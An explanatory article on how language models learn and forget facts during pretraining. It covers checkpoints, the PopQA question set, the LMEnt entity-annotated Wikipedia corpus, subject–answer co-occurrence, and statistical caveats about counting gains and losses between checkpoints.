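# Facts learned and forgotten during language model pretraining, and the role of subject–answer co-occurrence

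## Pretraining, checkpoints, facts and co-occurrence

A large language model gains most of its knowledge of the world during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. As pretraining continues, the model starts to answer some factual questions correctly and stops correctly answering others that it got right before. Researchers can observe both changes by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and asking each one the same questions. Much of their work is about how far the learning and forgetting of a fact depend on how often the training text mentions its subject and answer together, such as France and Paris, or a little-known film and its director.

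### How pretraining works

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example of a sentence about liking coffee with cream and something else, where a good model should give "sugar" a high probability. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over N tokens the loss is the average:

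training loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

This formula gives every token equal weight, whether or not it completes a fact. "Paris" after "The capital of France is" counts as much as "of" after "because". The model learns the capital of France only because that helps it predict some tokens.

At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern run at the Allen Institute for AI, in which a model with 7 billion parameters trained for one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of about 4 million tokens, or roughly 1.4 million steps.

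How far the weights move at each step depends on the learning rate, which changes on a schedule. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, it rose for the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then fell along a cosine-shaped curve to a tenth of that peak by the end. Other things being equal, a passage seen near the end of the run changes the weights far less than it would have near the peak. The model therefore learns less about new facts from late text, but that text also disturbs the facts it has already learned less. The schedule alone does not determine which effect is larger.

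### Checkpoints, and why the data must be public too

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one step of training. Developers save checkpoints mainly to restart a run after a crash, but each one is also a working model that anyone with the file can query. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a finished model is only a snapshot of a process, and that researchers cannot explain its behavior by studying that snapshot alone. The loss curve is a poor substitute for the checkpoints because each point on it averages over many tokens. *Position* cites recent work in which a smooth curve hid abrupt improvements in separate skills, which became visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of text.

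Researchers can compare two checkpoints with only the weights, but to explain a difference between them, they also need the training text and the order in which the model saw it. Suppose a model names a film's director correctly at step 20,000 and incorrectly at step 40,000. Researchers need the text to count how often the film and the director appeared together, and the order to tell whether those passages came before step 20,000, between the two checkpoints, or later.

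Few models meet all these conditions. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the available model families and found that the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in GPT-Neo, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT. They built the Pythia models to fill this gap. These models all went through their training text in the same order, and each has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps. A script prints the contents of any batch.

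The Allen Institute's OLMo models followed. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints with each model, along with tools that show which text it processed at each step. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the OLMo Team (2025) extended the practice to models of up to 32 billion parameters. These model families are now standard in studies of pretraining. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which skills appear, takes its checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360, a similar project.

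*LMEnt* is much smaller and is designed for studying facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked which entities each passage of English Wikipedia mentions, then trained 12 models on the text. An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or thing, whatever words refer to it. The annotation links "the team" to the Buffalo Bills when the context supports it, and distinguishes "Buffalo" the football team from "Buffalo" the city. Each chunk (a passage that the model processes as one unit) has a known place in the training order, so researchers can look up every training step at which a given entity appears.

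| Family | Parameters | Text per step | Pretraining text per model | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 2.1 million tokens | 300 billion tokens | 154 per model |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion and 32 billion | about 4 million and 8 million tokens | 5.9 trillion and 5.5 trillion tokens | all that the team saved |
| LMEnt | 170 million to 1 billion | about 33,000 tokens | 3.6 to 21.6 billion tokens | 110 per epoch |

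Step numbers from different studies are therefore not comparable. A thousand steps is about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia and about 33 million in LMEnt. The number of epochs also differs. Training of the standard Pythia models stopped before the end of the first epoch, so they never processed some of their training set. The longest LMEnt runs went through Wikipedia six times.

### What counts as a fact, and how to test one

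Most researchers treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as France, capital, Paris. Gottesman and colleagues drop the relation and define a fact as a pair of subject and answer. They consider the fact learned if the model correctly answers at least one question that links the two. This makes facts easier to count, but it merges some relations that a reader would keep apart. If one person both wrote and directed a film, a model that gets the director right and the screenwriter wrong still counts as having learned the fact.

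A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant simply continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Researchers often use a cloze prompt instead, which is an unfinished sentence whose natural next words are the answer, such as "The capital of France is". Gottesman and colleagues used another language model to rewrite their questions in this form. For example, a question about which network shows the comedy series *Funny or Die Presents* became a sentence ending in "airs on the TV network".

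The result can be read as the log probability of the correct answer or as accuracy, which depends on whether the correct answer is the most probable one, and the two can disagree. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", with invented numbers. An early checkpoint gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.05. At the next checkpoint, Sydney has 0.35 and Canberra 0.30. Canberra is now six times as probable, and its log probability has risen from −3.0 to −1.2, but accuracy has not changed because Sydney is still the top answer. At a third checkpoint, Sydney has 0.33 and Canberra 0.34, so accuracy rises even though Canberra's log probability has hardly changed. If Canberra then fell to 0.32, just behind Sydney, accuracy would show the fact as lost, even though Canberra would still be more than six times as probable as at the first checkpoint.

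For this reason, developers often prefer the continuous measure while a model is small. Ettinger and colleagues divide the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes, because small models' accuracy stays near chance on many tests and is little help in judging which training recipe is better. Accuracy still matters because a user sees only the model's top answer.

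### PopQA

The most common question set in this research is PopQA, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They took triples from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, and turned them into about 14,000 questions. The questions follow 16 templates, one for each relation, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" and "In what city was [subject] born?" A response counts as correct if it contains any answer that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation.

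Mallen and colleagues wanted PopQA to cover obscure subjects because famous ones dominated older question sets. They still had to favour better-known entities when sampling, since a plain random draw would have produced almost only obscure ones. Even so, most facts in PopQA are rare. Ettinger and colleagues report PopQA scores between 27% and 37% for ten open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The same models scored between 70% and 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The low PopQA scores leave plenty of room for gains, and the set holds many facts that a model might know only weakly.

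Mallen and colleagues found that models can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and that for a relation with few possible answers they tend to default to the most common one, such as red for a colour. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

### Popularity, mentions and co-occurrence

"Frequent fact" can mean at least three things. The popularity of a subject is how much attention people pay to it, which Mallen and colleagues measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. The mention count is the number of training passages that contain the subject. The co-occurrence count is the number that contain both the subject and the answer.

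A subject's popularity and number of mentions can differ greatly from how often it appears with the answer. For example, a hit film's Wikipedia page might draw a million views a month, and five thousand passages in the training text might mention the film, mostly to discuss its stars or its takings. If only six of those passages also name the composer of its score, the composer's identity is a rare fact by co-occurrence, even though it looks common by popularity or mentions. Conversely, hardly anyone may look up a small village, but nearly every passage that names it may also name its country.

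Mallen and colleagues chose page views because counting entities across billions of tokens takes a great deal of computation, and outsiders cannot do it at all for a model such as GPT-3, whose training text is private. They conceded that page views change over time and may not match how often the web discusses a subject. Gottesman and colleagues, who could make all three measurements on their own corpus, found that co-occurrence tracked accuracy best.

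Co-occurrence is a proxy for how often the text states the fact. A passage about the 2024 Olympics may name both France and Paris without mentioning that Paris is the capital of France. Longer chunks are also more likely to contain two unrelated names.

### Four histories of a fact

The practice of recording changes item by item comes from research on image classifiers. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted a "forgetting event" each time a classifier went from labelling a training image correctly to labelling it incorrectly, and a "learning event" for the reverse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifier learned only 31.3% of the images without forgetting them in any of five runs. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) applied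 both definitions to the language model BERT, comparing one epoch of training on a labelling task with the next.

We can classify facts the same way by comparing two checkpoints. A fact is kept if the model answers it correctly at both, gained if only at the second, lost if only at the first, and never known if at neither. Because the labels reflect only those two checkpoints, a gained fact may be one that the model knew before the first checkpoint and then lost, and the model may have answered a "never known" fact correctly in between.

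Now suppose that researchers test 1,000 facts, and that the model gets 300 right at the first checkpoint and 340 at the second. Here are two ways in which that could happen:

| History | Little turnover | Heavy turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 295 | 150 |
| Gained | 45 | 190 |
| Lost | 5 | 150 |
| Never known | 655 | 510 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 30%, 34% | 30%, 34% |

The change in accuracy shows only the net gain, which is gains minus losses. The net gain is 40 facts in both columns, and any number of losses from 0 to 300 would give the same two scores, provided the gains were 40 higher. The number of losses matters to anyone who relied on the earlier checkpoint, because one in sixty of its correct answers has since gone wrong with little turnover, compared with half with heavy turnover.

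## Counting gains and losses in a model trained on annotated Wikipedia

Gottesman and colleagues used LMEnt to count gains and losses separately. They tested one of their Wikipedia-trained models at regular intervals, recorded which facts it had gained and lost, and counted how many training chunks between tests contained both a fact's subject and its answer. The model kept losing facts whose subjects and answers had just appeared together again, and it lost frequent facts at a higher rate than rare ones. They published these results in 2025 and added to them in a later revision.

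The results depend on an accurate count of chunks, which requires knowing what each name in the text refers to.

### Tying a mention to an entity

LMEnt attaches Wikidata identifiers to phrases in the text. A chunk counts as mentioning the city of Buffalo if a phrase in it carries the city's identifier, Q40435, with a high enough score. LMEnt uses identifiers because a text search for "Buffalo" also returns chunks about the football team and the animal, and misses chunks that call the city "the Queen City" or "his hometown".

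Wikipedia's hyperlinks supply 115 million of these identifiers. When an editor links the word "Buffalo" to the article on the city, the link shows that the word refers to the city. But editors tend to link a name only once or twice per article, so most later mentions have no link.

Entity linking fills many of the gaps. An entity linker is a program that uses context to match a name to the most likely entry in a knowledge base, and it gives each match a confidence score. In an article about American football, it can match "Buffalo" to the Buffalo Bills even though no editor linked the word. Gottesman and colleagues ran an existing linker, ReFinED, over the corpus and obtained 203 million mentions.

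For phrases such as "the team" or "their", LMEnt uses coreference resolution, in which a program groups the phrases in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "the Buffalo Bills", "the team" and "their". The grouping does not show which entity the phrases refer to, so LMEnt copies identifiers from the phrases that already have one to the rest of the group.

Sometimes those members point to different entities. In one example from the paper, a group contains "the hospital" and "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo", and the longer phrase overlaps with mentions of both the hospital and the city. LMEnt chooses between them by comparing the wording. Let L be the length of the longest run of characters that two phrases share, and let |m| and |m′| be the lengths of the phrases. Their similarity is the harmonic mean of L/|m| and L/|m′|, which simplifies to:

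similarity = 2L / (|m| + |m′|)

"The hospital" shares a whole word with the hospital's name and almost nothing with "Buffalo", so its similarity to the hospital's name is higher. LMEnt then multiplies each similarity by the score of the phrase that already has an identifier, and keeps the highest product. Suppose an editor has linked "Buffalo" to the city, which gives that phrase a score of 1, and a later sentence contains "City of Buffalo". The two phrases have 7 and 15 characters and share a run of 7, so the new phrase scores 14/22, or 0.64.

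This comparison doesn't help with "their", which shares no useful wording with any name. In such cases LMEnt adds up the whole group's evidence for each candidate entity, then uses the softmax function to convert the totals into shares that sum to 1. If the phrases in a group give the Buffalo Bills a total of 2.9 and the city 0.9 (invented figures), the team's share is e^2.9 / (e^2.9 + e^0.9), or about 0.88. Every phrase in the group receives that score.

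The finished corpus has about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities. Nearly a million entities have exactly one hyperlink pointing to them, while 13,000 have more than 1,000. About 3 million have none, so LMEnt can recognise them only through the other two methods.

Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the annotation labeled George Kilroy, an escaped convict in an article about an Australian outlaw, as "The Message", a science fiction short story.

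### How much a plain text search misses

Researchers who count facts in larger corpora usually search for names as strings of characters. Gottesman and colleagues compared LMEnt with four versions of this method. The versions either respected or ignored capital letters, and searched either for the standard name alone or for Wikidata's list of aliases as well. For the city of Buffalo, the methods match very different text:

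| Method | Examples of what it matches |
|---|---|
| Standard name only | "Buffalo, New York" |
| Standard name and aliases | "Buffalo, NY", "City of Light", "The Queen City", "The Nickel City" |
| LMEnt | "Buffalo", "the City of Buffalo", "this city", "a town on the banks of Lake Erie", "his hometown" |

The comparison used 1,000 PopQA entities, ranging from rarely to very often linked. LMEnt retrieved a chunk if one of its phrases was hyperlinked to the entity or scored at least 0.6 as a match for it in entity linking or the wording comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each chunk really mentioned the entity, based on a short window of text around the mentions. It checked up to 100 chunks per entity and method. Three graduate students also labelled 100 mentions, and a statistical test showed that Gemini's judgments were at least comparable to those of a randomly chosen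 student.

LMEnt retrieved more correct chunks than the alternative for between 66% and 80% of the entities, depending on the method. The paper's abstract says it outperforms existing tools "by as much as 80.4%", but that figure is a share of entities, not the increase in correct chunks retrieved.

A search for the standard name "Buffalo, New York" misses most of what a text contains about the city, because few writers use the full form every time. Adding aliases finds more chunks, but many are wrong. For example, Buffalo's alias "City of Light" more often refers to Paris. When Gottesman and colleagues looked further down the lists of retrieved chunks, at least 97% of LMEnt's were still correct. The figure fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included aliases.

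Missed mentions distort counts of pairs even more than counts of single mentions. If a search finds half of the chunks that mention a subject and half of those that mention the answer, and the two kinds of miss are independent, it finds only a quarter of the chunks that contain both. A fact with eight shared chunks would then appear to have two. The same error would hardly change the ranking of a fact with thousands of shared chunks.

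The comparison provides little evidence about pronouns and descriptions. Removing coreference from LMEnt barely changed its results, which Gottesman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of judging such chunks in isolation. One chunk referred to Donald Trump only in the phrase "his Mexico City Policy", and a judge who sees only that chunk cannot tell whose policy it was. The instructions to Gemini also excluded mentions that a reader has to infer from context. The test therefore supports the hyperlinks and the entity linker much more strongly than it supports the coreference scores.

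### Placing each chunk in the training run

To trace a fact, a researcher searches LMEnt's index for chunks that contain the identifiers of both the fact's subject and its answer, then looks up the training steps at which the model processed those chunks.

The corpus contains 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks, averaging about 340 tokens, or a few paragraphs, each. Each training step uses 32,768 tokens, or about 96 chunks, so one pass through the corpus takes about 109,000 steps. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models, one for each combination of size (170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters) and training length (one, two, four or six epochs).

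On PopQA questions about popular entities, these models do about as well as Pythia and OLMo models of similar size, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. The 600-million-parameter model beats an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 84 billion tokens, four times as many as in the longest LMEnt run. An encyclopedia is dense in facts, so a small model can learn many of them from relatively little text.

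The models are much weaker on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The largest model scores 2.5% after six epochs, compared with 32.4% for the finished OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. One of the 12 runs also seems to have gone wrong. On SciQ, a multiple-choice science test with four options, the 170-million-parameter model trained for four epochs scores 23.7%, while the models of the same size trained for two and six epochs score about 70%.

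Gottesman and colleagues name the small models and the small corpus as limitations of their work. Developers now train language models on more than 10 trillion tokens, many of them from sources such as computer code that contain few facts about the world. Models also go through later stages of training after pretraining, which LMEnt does not cover.

### Which frequency goes with correct answers

Before tracking facts over the course of training, Gottesman and colleagues tested which measure of frequency best matches the questions a trained model answers correctly. Using the 1-billion-parameter model after six epochs, they sorted the PopQA questions in five ways: by the page views of the subject, the page views of the answer, the number of chunks that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both.

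Accuracy followed the last of these, the co-occurrence count, most closely. This is expected from the training objective, because the model cannot learn to connect a subject with its answer from a chunk that mentions only the subject. A count of the answer alone can track accuracy to some extent even where the model has learned nothing about the subject, because a model that falls back on common answers will still get some questions right. For example, "United States" is the answer to many questions about a subject's country, and it appears in a huge number of chunks, almost all of them unrelated to the subject of any given question.

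The pattern was similar in OLMo 2, Pythia and SmolLM2 models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. These models were trained on far more than Wikipedia, but the co-occurrence counts in this comparison came from LMEnt's annotation of Wikipedia. How often two entities appear together in Wikipedia therefore seems to be a fair guide to how often they do in a broader corpus. Researchers who cannot search a model's training text may be able to use the Wikipedia counts instead, at least for the kinds of entity that PopQA covers.

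These results are correlations. When a subject and answer appear together in many chunks, the answer may also be easy to guess, or the chunks may state the fact in many different ways. Sorting questions by frequency cannot separate these effects from the effect of repetition.

Model size matters mainly for common facts. All the LMEnt models learned from the same text, so Gottesman and colleagues could compare sizes without differences in data. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but size had little effect on facts with between 1 and 100 shared chunks.

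Increasing model size thus seems to improve learning when evidence is plentiful, without reducing the amount of evidence needed. But the largest of these models has only 1 billion parameters, and the boundary of 100 chunks may depend on model size. A model a hundred times larger could well show the same improvement on facts with 20 shared chunks. Gottesman and colleagues leave this question to future work.

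### How the gains and losses were counted

To count gains and losses over time, Gottesman and colleagues evaluated the 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They don't specify in the main text which of the four models of that size they used, but they identify it in the figure captions and in the appendix on knowledge acquisition as the one trained for six epochs. That run lasted about 655,000 steps, which gives 32 full intervals and a shorter final one.

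PopQA is small enough for such repeated testing. Gottesman and colleagues also had PAQ, a set of 65 million machine-generated questions, but they estimated that testing one checkpoint on all of it would take 200 days on a single high-end processor. At that speed, PopQA's 14,000 questions take about an hour.

The procedure for one interval, from step X to step X + 20,000, is as follows:

1. Find every PopQA fact whose subject and answer appeared together in at least one chunk during the interval.
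2. Count those chunks. The result is the frequency of the fact in that interval.
3. Check whether the model had learned the fact (at least one correct answer) at step X and at step X + 20,000.
4. Record a gain or a loss if the two results differ.

Some invented cases show what the procedure records between steps 200,000 and 220,000:

| Fact | Shared chunks in the interval | Learned at step 200,000 | Learned at step 220,000 | Result |
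|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | no | yes | gain of a rare fact |
| B | 1,400 | yes | no | loss of a frequent fact |
| C | 40 | yes | yes | neither |
| D | 0 | yes | no | outside the count |

The model has lost fact D, but the results leave out this loss because no chunk in the interval contained both names. Every loss that Gottesman and colleagues report is therefore of a fact whose subject and answer had appeared together again since the model last answered correctly. The results cannot show how the model forgets facts after they stop appearing in the training text. Studying that requires experiments that control when a fact appears.

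The procedure treats a fact as a pair of entities, so it also misses some cases where the model learns one relation between a pair and forgets another. For example, if the same person directed and wrote a film, and the model goes from correctly naming only the director to correctly naming only the screenwriter, the procedure records neither a gain nor a loss.

The frequencies are for one interval of 20,000 steps, not the whole corpus. In that interval the model processes about 655 million tokens, or 18% of Wikipedia. If a fact's chunks are spread evenly, 10 of them in one interval correspond to about 55 in the whole corpus and about 330 exposures over six epochs. A fact with more than 1,000 shared chunks in an interval has about 5,500 or more in the corpus. A fact with a single chunk in all of Wikipedia appears only six times in the entire run, so it can be counted in at most six intervals.

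### Frequent facts were gained and lost more often

The model learned a substantial number of facts in the first 20,000 steps. It was untrained at the start of this interval, so it had no facts to lose. From the second interval until the end of training, it gained some facts and lost others.

The more chunks in an interval contained the subject and the answer together, the larger the percentages of facts that the model gained and lost. In the first version of the paper, Gottesman and colleagues report that gains rose more than losses, so the net gain was also larger for frequent facts.

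The revised version reports that the model lost 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times and gained 8% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together 1 to 10 times. These percentages describe different groups of facts, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net gain.

The 5.2% loss is hard to explain by a lack of exposure. More than 1,000 shared chunks in 20,000 steps means about one every 20 steps on average. Unless those chunks were concentrated early in the interval, the model had seen the pair many times in the few hundred steps before it gave the wrong answer.

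One possible reason is that a chunk mentioning both entities may not train the model to recall the fact in the direction the question tests. For example, a passage about the television network HBO that then lists its comedies trains the model to predict a show's name after the network's name, but a question about which network airs the show requires the reverse. A chunk can also mention both entities without stating the relation, or state it next to a competing answer, as when a passage about France discusses both Paris and Lyon. The other chunks in each batch also matter, because every training step adjusts weights that many facts share.

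Gottesman and colleagues write that it is unclear why losses become more common as frequency rises. Part of the reason may be that a model can lose only facts it has already learned, and it has learned more of the frequent ones. Some losses may also be small shifts between two answers of nearly equal probability. In the revised version, Gottesman and colleagues find that inconsistent answers during training are a sign that a fact will be easier to edit through the prompt.

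During an interval, 8% of the rarest facts, those with only 1 to 10 shared chunks, changed from wrong to right, so learning was not confined to facts with hundreds of shared chunks. The chunks in that interval were not necessarily responsible for the whole change. From the second epoch onwards, the model had already trained on the same passages, and the latest pass may only have raised an answer that was already close to the top.

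The training settings make it risky to apply these rates to other models. Gottesman and colleagues chose a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻³, the highest of the six values they tried and about 17 times the peak in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run. Their batches were also less than a hundredth the size of those in the Olmo 3 run. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which way the weights should move, and a high learning rate turns that noise into larger movements. Both would tend to increase turnover, although differences in model size and in the optimiser's other settings rule out a direct comparison with Olmo 3. The direction of the trends seems more likely to hold in other models than the figure of 5.2%.

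### When the learning happened

The learning rate rose over the first 1,000 steps and then declined for the rest of the run, yet the model learned most in the last interval, when the rate was lowest. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that knowledge acquisition did not correlate with the learning rate.

The learning rate may still have had an effect. In a single run, it falls as training proceeds, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other things that change over time. By the last interval, the model was near the end of its sixth pass through Wikipedia and had already read most chunks five times. Those earlier readings may have brought many facts close to the point where the model ranks the correct answer above the alternatives.

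The low learning rate could even have helped, because text seen late in training then disturbs weakly held facts less. Knowledge the model accumulated earlier may therefore begin to appear in its top answers. Separating this effect from that of repeated exposure to the text would require at least two runs over the same text with different learning-rate schedules.

In the revised version, Gottesman and colleagues also looked at individual relations and found that the model learned facts about countries and facts about religions at different times. An average over all of PopQA hides this because it combines 16 relations that the model learned at different times.

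Such differences may not reflect how hard the facts are to store. If a model changes its default answer from one religion to another, it will suddenly get many questions right and many others wrong. It could also start guessing countries from the spelling of names before it learns anything about the particular people or villages.

### Names, pronouns and descriptions

Two facts can have the same co-occurrence count even if the subject is always named in full in the chunks for one fact and mostly called "she", "the city" or "the band" in the chunks for the other. In the revised version, Gottesman and colleagues report that the form of the mention also affects learning. This would be hard to find with a string search, which retrieves only chunks that contain a name.

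The form may matter because PopQA questions give the subject's name. When a chunk states that "the city" lies on Lake Erie, the model can connect the lake with Buffalo only by using earlier text to identify the city, and a chunk that begins in the middle of an article may not contain that text. A sentence that names Buffalo requires no such inference, and its wording is closer to the later question.

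The distinction could help developers as well as researchers. For future experiments, Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing pronouns and descriptions in pretraining text with explicit names, which would make each passage easier to connect with its subject without changing the number of passages. They also suggest changing the order in which a model reads the passages about an entity.

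## How far a count of gains and losses can be trusted

In the LMEnt run, losses were more common among frequent facts than rare ones, but this does not show that a frequent fact, once learned, is easier to forget. The percentages depend on which facts they cover, and some answers would change between checkpoints even if the model learned and forgot nothing. A different kind of question might also reveal different losses.

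### Lost out of how many?

A model can lose a fact only if it knew it. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 rare facts and 1,000 frequent facts through one interval of training, with these invented results:

| | Rare facts | Frequent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | 50 (5%) | 660 (66%) |
| Lost by the end | 5 | 53 |
| Losses as a share of all facts | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Losses as a share of known facts | 10% | 8% |

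To compare how well a model retains frequent and rare facts, we need to measure losses as a share of the facts it had already learned. By that measure, the model was slightly less likely to lose frequent facts than rare ones, although losses as a share of all facts were ten times as high among the frequent ones.

In the revised LMEnt paper, Gottesman and colleagues define the percentages of facts learned and forgotten over all facts that appeared in an interval, whether or not the model knew them at the start. Their models finish with about 66% accuracy on PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together. If a model had already known 66% of the most frequent facts when an interval began, the reported loss of 5.2% would be about 7.9% of the facts it knew.

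The same conversion could change the rate far more for rare facts. Overall accuracy on PopQA, which consists mostly of rare facts, is 7.4%. At that level, losing 1% of all facts would mean losing about 14% of the known ones. So although reported losses rise with frequency, known facts may still be less likely to be forgotten if they are frequent. Checking this would require counting the facts known at the start of each interval in each frequency group.

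Gains have the opposite problem, because a model can gain only facts it doesn't already know. If it knows 5% of rare facts, a gain of 8% of all rare facts is 8.4% of the unknown ones. If it knows 66% of frequent facts, a gain of 8% of all frequent facts is almost a quarter of the unknown ones. Dividing gains by all facts understates how readily the model learns the frequent facts it is still missing.

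### Changes without learning or forgetting

Suppose that a fact has a constant chance p of a correct answer at every checkpoint, and that each result is independent of the others. The model's hold on the fact never changes. Even so, the chance of a correct answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse. For a large group of such facts, the expected results are:

| p | Gains, share of all facts | Losses, share of all facts | Losses, share of facts answered correctly at the first checkpoint |
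|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |

The last column shows the problem with simply switching to the share of known facts. If researchers call a fact known after one correct answer, they include facts that the model got right by luck, and most of these will soon look lost. This will affect rare facts most, because luck accounts for a larger share of the correct answers about them.

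A checkpoint normally gives the same top answer to the same prompt every time. The chance in this model represents small weight changes between checkpoints, which can reorder two answers of nearly equal probability. Even if only 21% of the frequent facts in LMEnt had a p of 0.5 and the other 79% never changed, noise alone would produce losses of about 5.2%.

Noise would also produce gains of 5.2%. Because it adds the same expected amount to gains and losses, it cancels out of the net gain. An excess of gains over losses is therefore evidence of learning even when neither count is reliable by itself.

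Results from neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent, since the checkpoints have similar weights. If the two results have a correlation of r, the expected gains and losses each shrink to p(1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 0.5 and r at 0.6, that is 10%, down from 25%. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart could help tell noise from forgetting, because losses from noise should level off once r is close to zero, while losses from steady forgetting should keep accumulating.

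### Variation between checkpoints and between runs

Measured scores fluctuate between checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints.

Gains and losses cancel in a total score. Suppose noise produces average gains of 2% and losses of 2% between checkpoints on a set of 1,000 questions. Any two checkpoints then disagree on about 40 questions. If the questions vary independently, though, the total score has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 percentage points, and 30 checkpoints would typically span about 1.8 points. The total score could therefore be as steady as the one Heineman and colleagues measured even if dozens of answers changed between any two checkpoints.

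To study other sources of noise, the researchers trained 20 more models of the same size. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. Tests whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs. R², which measures how closely two quantities are related on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A single run can therefore show fairly well which tests are noisy, but not which facts another run would have learned.

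A model's answers to individual questions are less steady than its total score. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and computer code. Their plots of single questions for the largest model show many answers switching between right and wrong long after early training. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the standard deviation of that model's score was 0.6 points for the average across all tasks, 1.2 for open question answering and 2.9 for multiple choice.

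Nishida and colleagues also measured the average absolute change in score between consecutive checkpoints. For a question marked simply right or wrong, this is the share of comparisons in which the result flips, which is 2p(1 − p) under the noise model. They found no consistent relationship between this measure and model size. That is some reason to expect the problem in larger models too, although all seven models were trained on the same data and none had more than 13 billion parameters.

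Differences between complete runs are larger still. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size using different random seeds. The seeds set the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the largest model.

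The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On ARC Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, kappa between runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The other 37.5% need not all be noise in the sense used above, because two runs may have securely learned different things. But the list of facts that a model gained or lost still depends partly on its seed.

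### The form of the question

Even with a steady checkpoint, the result depends on how researchers question the model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The facts covered five relations, with 46 facts for each: a country's capital, its official language, the country of a landmark, the city of a company's headquarters and the instrument a musician plays.

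They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. In three formats, the model produces the answer by continuing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. In the other three, it recognises the answer by choosing the correct option, choosing the incorrect option or judging a statement true or false. One hundred of the checkpoints are spaced about 14,000 steps apart in the main pretraining stage, and five come from later stages.

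Elhelo and colleagues decided whether the model could reliably retrieve a fact by looking at the probability of the first token of the correct answer. They corrected it for guessing, where q is the model's probability and c is the chance level:

corrected score = (q − c) / (1 − c)

The model counts as having retrieved a fact in a given format if the average over the wordings exceeds 0.6. This requires an average probability above 0.6 for an open question, where c is 0, above 0.7 for a question with four options, and above 0.8 for a true-or-false statement. The fact "emerges" in that format at the first checkpoint that passes this threshold.

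A model may also fail because it can't yet handle a format. Elhelo and colleagues therefore count the model as able to use a format from the first checkpoint where it retrieves at least 25% of the facts in that format. By this measure, it could continue sentences and fill in blanks by step 70,000, answer open questions by step 85,000 and handle multiple choice by step 99,000. It couldn't judge statements until a late stage of training on long documents.

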